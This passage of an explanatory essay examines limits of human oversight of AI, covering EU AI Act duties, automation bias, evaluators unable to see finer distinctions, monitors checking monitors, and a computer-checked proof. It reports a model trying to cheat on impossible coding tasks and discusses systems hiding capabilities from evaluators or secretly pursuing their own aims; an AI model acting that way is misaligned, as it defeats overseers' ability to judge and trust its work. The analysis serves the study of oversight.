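When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, as *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) explains.

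These duties do not apply yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include hiring and policing. For AI built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

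Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these list what overseers must do but rarely address whether people can do it for every decision. This objection clearly applies to the clause on automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law relies mainly on developers to deal with this bias, and so does not adequately address its causes in design and the workplace. People can also be aware of a weakness without overcoming it. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the AI was sometimes wrong, yet online research still made them more confident in its wrong answers.

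The law requires systems that people can oversee effectively, so a system too fast or too complicated for any overseer would break the rule. But it is hard to show whether a given system complies. Technical standards could define a test, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards requested for high-risk AI, and it covers how companies manage quality. Langer and colleagues suggest measuring how well overseers detect and override wrong outputs. Planting errors in the outputs would make this possible, at least for the kinds of error that testers anticipate.

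### Differences that a judge cannot see

Suppose a judge who can't tell red from green tests other people's colour vision by showing them a card and asking for one of the same colour. Someone with full colour vision can hand back a red card for a green one, and the judge will accept it. Someone who confuses blue with yellow will eventually be caught, because the judge sees that difference. Passing the test shows that a person can see at least the differences the judge sees, but it can't rule out that they see more.

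In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a general version of this for tests of AI systems. If a system draws finer distinctions than its evaluator, it can behave as though it does not, and the evaluator cannot detect this from its answers. Harder questions do not solve the problem, but a sharper evaluator may, as may several evaluators who each notice something the others miss.

The same reasoning applies to an overseer. If a sound argument and a subtly flawed one look identical to a reviewer, the reviewer must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them. Higher pay will not help unless it leads the reviewer to notice the difference. In the theorem, a difference is either visible or invisible, but a real reviewer may notice it on some days and miss it on others. The theorem also applies to a particular reviewer with particular tools. A reviewer who can run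 the code can detect more flaws than one who can only read it, so the theorem does not show that any AI output is impossible for every reviewer to check.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute apply similar concerns to AI systems that do AI safety research. They worry most about "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One reason for their concern is that AI companies train their models on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others. Suppose 80 of every 100 errors are easy to spot, and training removes 72 of those but none of the rest. Of the 28 errors left, 20 are hard to spot, so a reviewer will find a smaller share of the errors even though the research has improved.

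Some errors may also be unlike any that people make. An AI running an experiment might choose a file name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test, and a reviewer may not think to check for this. Other results might depend on concepts that no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues offer these as arguments about the future, and accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. This shows that models produce bad work, but not that reviewers miss it.

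Bowkis and colleagues' argument about combining evidence does not depend on unfamiliar kinds of error. They imagine ten research papers, each suggesting that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own aims. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds, and each result is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 1,024 to 1, and the risk that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same unproven assumption and together provide no more evidence than one, the odds are 2 to 1 and the risk is 33%. Each paper may be correct on its own, so someone who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that a dangerous system could cause a catastrophe first.

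### Reducing and sharing the reviewers' work

The simplest remedy for too much review work is to accept less of it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) considers institutions that must accept material from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, an increase the trade press linked to AI. If the total review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth to 15% nearly doubles the time before overload.

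Naito proposes estimating the work in each submission from things a clerk can count, such as pages, claims and citations, and capping the total that enters review while the rest waits. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone, but this advantage usually disappeared if the cap's effect faded within about six years. The cap would also delay some good work, because page counts don't show whether a long application is valuable. Naito describes it as a way to gain time. It would be of little use in a hospital, where the number of patients already limits the number of scans.

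Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) propose in *Managing Verification Debt* that researchers be free to explore AI suggestions, but that the suggestions be checked before anyone relies on them. They call the unfinished checking "verification debt". Before each major decision, a named person would have to either check the claims it depends on or openly accept the risk of not checking them. This puts effort where errors would do the most damage, provided someone can tell which claims the decision depends on.

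Better interfaces could make each check quicker. Passi and Singh want users to be able to click on part of an answer and see the steps that produced it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deliberate pauses, rotating overseers before they tire, and ensuring that they keep practising the underlying work. These proposals are sensible, but they may not work. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the layout of reasoning that people liked most was among the worst for finding errors. Tests of whole teams could show whether a new display helps overseers catch more mistakes.

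A second AI system could also check the first. Naito objects that someone must then check the checker, but the same is true of human reviewers, and what matters is how many errors are left. If the first system is wrong on 1% of tasks and the second catches 80% of its errors, the error rate falls to 0.2%. But if half of the errors come from training that the two systems share, and the second misses all of those and catches 80% of the rest, the rate falls only to 0.6%. Mahran similarly concludes that an additional monitor sharpens an evaluation only if it can draw a distinction that the existing ones cannot.

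AI assistance also makes the human reviewer's job harder. At an error rate of 0.2%, the reward needed in the earlier example rises from $111 to $556 per right answer. Breaking a difficult question into easier parts may help, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still require judgement. They also note that existing methods do not recombine uncertain answers well when those answers depend on one another.

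### Trusting a proof without reading it

The publication Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which work on computer-checked mathematics, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 24 years.

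Nobody had to read the whole proof, because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic and what has already been established. It makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the step, or whether anyone finds it persuasive. The check is as strict on the last line as on the first and, unlike human review, doesn't depend on attention or incentives. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, describes further computer checks that confirmed the proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

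People still have to trust the kernel, so independent checks are useful, and they also have to read the statement that the proof establishes. As Celik and Al-Hashimi note, a computer can check a proof against an encoded statement, but people must judge whether that statement expresses the intended problem. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. If the encoded version covered only the zeros up to some fixed height, the computer could accept a correct proof of a much weaker claim. Mathematicians can check a short statement and its definitions, though they could not read 17 million lines.

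Most AI-written research lacks this kind of guarantee. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts while mathematicians were still absorbing its earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. The new manuscripts were at different stages of checking, and the company later revised or withdrew some of them. Even when a proof is certified, people still have to understand why the result is true and what else follows from it.

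A computer can check only the arithmetic in a probability judgement about the world. In the screening clinic example, Lean could confirm that the stated figures give a flagged patient a 15.5% chance of being ill. It could not confirm the 2% base rate, which someone has to establish by counting the clinic's patients. Lean would also accept both calculations of the risk in the example of the ten safety papers, 0.1% if the papers are independent and 33% if they all depend on one assumption. No rule of logic determines whether the papers are independent or share that assumption.

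A single outcome also cannot show whether the flagged patient's chance of being ill was 15.5%. The clinic can test the figure by following several hundred similar patients. Someone assessing a new kind of AI system has no such record of outcomes, and may have to decide whether to release the system before anyone can begin to collect one.
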